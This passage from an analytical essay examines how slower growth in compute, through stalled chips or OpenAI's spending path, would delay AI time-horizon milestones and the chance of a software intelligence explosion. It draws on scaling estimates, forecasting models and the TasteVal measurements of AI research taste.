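3. The time horizon grows at γ times the combined growth rates of C and A, where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 percent more effective compute.
4. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the horizon grows at γ(1 + λ/β)g.

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

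Whitfill and his co-authors put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times as much training compute would raise the horizon 2.8-fold if algorithms stayed the same. If experimental compute also rose tenfold, better algorithms would eventually bring the total increase to about 7.7-fold.

The proportional rule describes steady growth, so it doesn't apply right after compute stops growing. Progress would slow gradually instead of stopping at once. Suppose the efficiency of algorithms has been growing 3.5-fold a year, β is 0.5, and experimental compute then stops growing. The growth rate of efficiency would halve after about 1.6 years. After five years, algorithms would be 17 times as efficient as when compute stopped growing, compared with more than 500 times if the old pace had continued.

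When Whitfill and his co-authors added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

### A test on two families of models

If γ is constant, models that differ only in training compute should form a straight line on a chart of time horizon against compute with logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the models' time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

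They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted one slope to all 30 data points. This shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Llama's developers had trained every size on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9 percent.

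This supports the third step of the argument but does not test the second. Models within a family share their algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether better algorithms depend on more experiments. A downward-bending curve fitted slightly better than the straight line, at 97.2 percent. If that bend is real, each extra unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the last, and a slowdown causes longer delays.

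### The delays on OpenAI's spending plans

To estimate the delays, the three researchers used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute to 2030, which The Information had reported in September 2025. After 2030, they assumed compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past pace, so the slowdown in their scenario comes only from spending.

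On this path, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches that horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. A one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability is delayed by only two years, or by seven with the downward-bending curve. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed.

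Models have since improved faster than that forecast assumed. A work month is 167 hours, which *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares to the first project of a new employee. Getting there from the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, takes 3.4 doublings, because log₂(167/16) is 3.4. The time needed depends on which of the doubling times from METR (2026) continues:

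| Doubling time | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10 months | 20 months |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 15 months | 29 months |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 22 months | 44 months |

Halving the growth rate here means compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold. Counting from April 2026, the middle row gives July 2027 if growth continues and September 2028 if it slows. Even the 196-day trend reaches a work month in early 2028 if compute keeps growing. The slowdown in the OpenAI scenario would then come too late to delay this milestone much, although it could still delay harder ones.

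If chip price-performance stopped improving and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, growth would fall by a quarter rather than half, and the 15 months would become about 19.

OpenAI's newer plans also imply a mild slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the company expects its data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If computation per watt also rises by a third each year, OpenAI's computing power would grow 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold. By the proportional rule, the 15 months would become 17.

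All these dates come from extrapolating a measure that is already unreliable above 16 hours. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend much beyond one work month, because by then AI may be speeding up its own development and shortages may be slowing the growth of compute.

### Software progress on fixed hardware

The proportional rule leaves out AI systems that do AI research. Whitfill and his co-authors acknowledge that they rule out a software intelligence explosion by making experiments the only input. In such an explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, because better AI does more research, which produces better algorithms and so even better AI.

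Whether such a loop accelerates or fades depends on how much research each improvement adds. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. When algorithms become three times as efficient, a model's score rises by about seven points. By their estimate of the return to research, developers then need three times as much research effort to keep algorithms improving at the same pace. The seven-point gain supplies that effort only if each point raises research effort by about 15 percent.

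The actual gain seems to have been lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive after a 16-point rise since February 2025, which works out at 9 percent a point. At that rate, seven points would raise research effort only 1.9-fold, and progress on fixed hardware would slow down. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also see signs that the gain per point is rising, so the loop could still become self-sustaining.

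Another model, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), produces an intelligence explosion in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli argues that an explosion requires AI to improve in two ways at once. It has to take over a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will slow progress. It also has to do more work per unit of compute, or developers will spread the same chips more thinly as AI takes on more tasks. The returns to both kinds of improvement must exceed 1, and Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second.

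The second return is the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations, and it depends heavily on how fast algorithms become more efficient. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so 49 percent is on the high side for a world in which hardware has stalled.

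### When research needs bigger experiments

Experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took 10 percent. Even if AI supplied unlimited researchers, they would still have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

Whether researchers can make up for scarce chips depends on what they need to test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two models to estimate how well research labour substitutes for compute. In the basic model, it substitutes well, so an intelligence explosion could happen on fixed hardware. In the other model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, so more labour or compute achieves little without more of the other. Their data were too limited to show which model is right.

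Part of the gain from past algorithms also depended on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level that took more compute. Other changes, such as a better method of adjusting a model during training, saved roughly the same share of compute at every scale.

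If some gains appear only at large scale, treating better algorithms as equivalent to more hardware overstates how far software could progress on fixed hardware. Cunningham and his co-authors illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. Real progress is less extreme, since some methods do help at every scale.

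Experiments that depend on one another also take time, because even a million virtual researchers can't start the second experiment in a series until they have the result of the first. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a July 2026 report that concluded that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

### What forecasting models assume about compute

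AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the trend in time horizons, then adjusts it down for slower growth in compute and staff and up for AI's help with research. It first estimates when AI will automate all of a company's coding, then when AI will match the best human researchers and how fast progress will go after that.

Slower growth in compute mostly affects the later dates in the forecast. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the median date for automated coding in mid-2032 but gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2085. The group explains that the late dates are spread over many years because compute and staff grow more slowly further into the future. If AI doesn't reach the milestone while compute is growing fast, it may take decades longer.

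Once AI has automated coding, experiments become the main constraint on progress in the model. In a modified version, a company that lost nine-tenths of its compute for training, experiments and AI researchers would progress about six times more slowly than if that compute had stayed at its old level. The 80 percent range is 3.5 to 8 times.

A formula explains why the slowdown is less than tenfold:

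slowdown = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

Here k is the factor by which research effort falls at first, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If cutting compute to a tenth reduces research effort to a quarter and β is 0.8, the slowdown is sixfold. The company keeps its trained models and can still improve its algorithms. But with less training compute, it needs better algorithms to reach the same ability, and those are harder to find. If β is very high, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. A plateau is much milder than such a cut, because developers keep the chips they have.

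METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, also includes a slowdown around 2030 and still gives an early date. Its model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. From 2030 its growth slows gradually, from twofold a year to 1.25-fold a year in 2058. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 percent a year.

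The model's median date for AI to automate 99 percent of AI research is 2032. Kwa assumed that in early 2026 algorithms were already improving fivefold a year and AI was automating between a quarter and half of research tasks, so most of the progress happens before the slowdown or soon after it. To get a date after 2036, Kwa had to assume both that ideas quickly get harder to find and that AI takes over research tasks slowly.

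Kwa lists what would have to happen for AI progress to "hit a wall": compute and staff would grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody would find a better design for AI models, and companies would run out of new ways to use compute productively. These inputs to Kwa's model are mostly educated guesses, and Kwa could not test the model on earlier years because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

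### Measuring research taste

In the AI Futures Model, the fastest progress on limited hardware comes from better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A researcher with good taste wastes fewer experiments. Forecasters relied on judgment to estimate how fast AI was acquiring this skill until *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, eight open-ended problems in AI research. On each problem, the model proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the programs. This kept coding skill from affecting the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

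The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needed 20 to reach the same result, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

At that pace, taste would improve 16-fold in a year. Experimental compute has grown about threefold a year, so if hardware plateaued, better taste could more than make up for the lost growth for as long as taste kept improving this fast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model, the chance of an acceleration from taste alone rose from 51 to 88 percent. The median date for superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They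 call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

Other results from the same tests are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer but not much better at improving on it. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained an essentially new component, but the human experts' submissions didn't either.

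The tests also leave out the choice of which problem to work on, and experiments on a single chip are a poor substitute for experiments on thousands. If research does need ever larger experiments, a high score on small ones is weak evidence about whether taste can replace hardware.

Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to the condition from Cunningham and his co-authors. If AI ran the whole laboratory, progress on fixed hardware would sustain itself across most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, so the result depends heavily on how much of the work people still do.

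### Three paths for compute

The effect of a plateau depends on what stalls and when. In the table, a sudden jump means AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within months. The first column assumes price-performance stays at today's level, and the second assumes the growth rate of compute halves around 2030.

| | Chips stall now | Compute growth slows around 2030 | Growth continues |
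|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on dates | Each doubling of the time horizon takes a third longer while spending keeps growing, and much longer if it doesn't | Little change before 2030; each later doubling takes twice as long | Month-long tasks in 2027 or early 2028 on METR's trends |
| Chance of a sudden jump | Lower, and dependent on software | Highest before the slowdown; afterwards dependent on software | Highest, because software and hardware both improve |
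| What still improves | Algorithms, research taste, and the number of chips | The same, plus chips themselves, but more slowly | All of these |

The first path could get much worse after a few years. Leading developers have increased their spending on training about 3.4-fold a year, while total spending on AI chips has grown 1.7-fold a year. If chips stalled and developers' spending slowed to the industry's rate, training compute would grow at a third of its old rate on a logarithmic scale. By the proportional rule, each doubling of the time horizon would then take three times as long. Power would also run short sooner, because if chips' price-performance stalled, their energy efficiency probably would too.

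On the second path, the most important question is whether AI automates research before 2030, while experimental compute is still growing fast. If automation comes later, developers have to rely more on software, and the chance of a jump depends on whether Whitfill and Wu's scissors model is right. The years before a slowdown are therefore unusually important to a forecaster, because a milestone that AI narrowly misses then could slip by several years.

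Continued growth in compute doesn't guarantee a jump either. The algorithms could run into diminishing returns, or AI could improve mainly at tasks with easily checked answers. In 2025, before the recent acceleration in METR's figures, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

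### If the plateau comes after the level that matters

Hardware could also level off after AI can do most research. In late 2026, AI is cheap and does some parts of this work well. In TasteVal, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. But *rTaste* (2026), a study of how agents judge the experiments they propose, cites an assessment of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

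If AI learned to do that work too, it could still do it after a later plateau, because developers could keep running the models they had trained. The number of chips would limit how many copies could run at once, but better algorithms would raise that limit. If they cut the computation each copy needs to a third every year, the same chips could run nine times as many copies after two years.

A hardware plateau could still prevent AI from advancing much further. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI matches the best human researchers, but progress then stops accelerating and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more compute is available. In others, superintelligence arrives within months.
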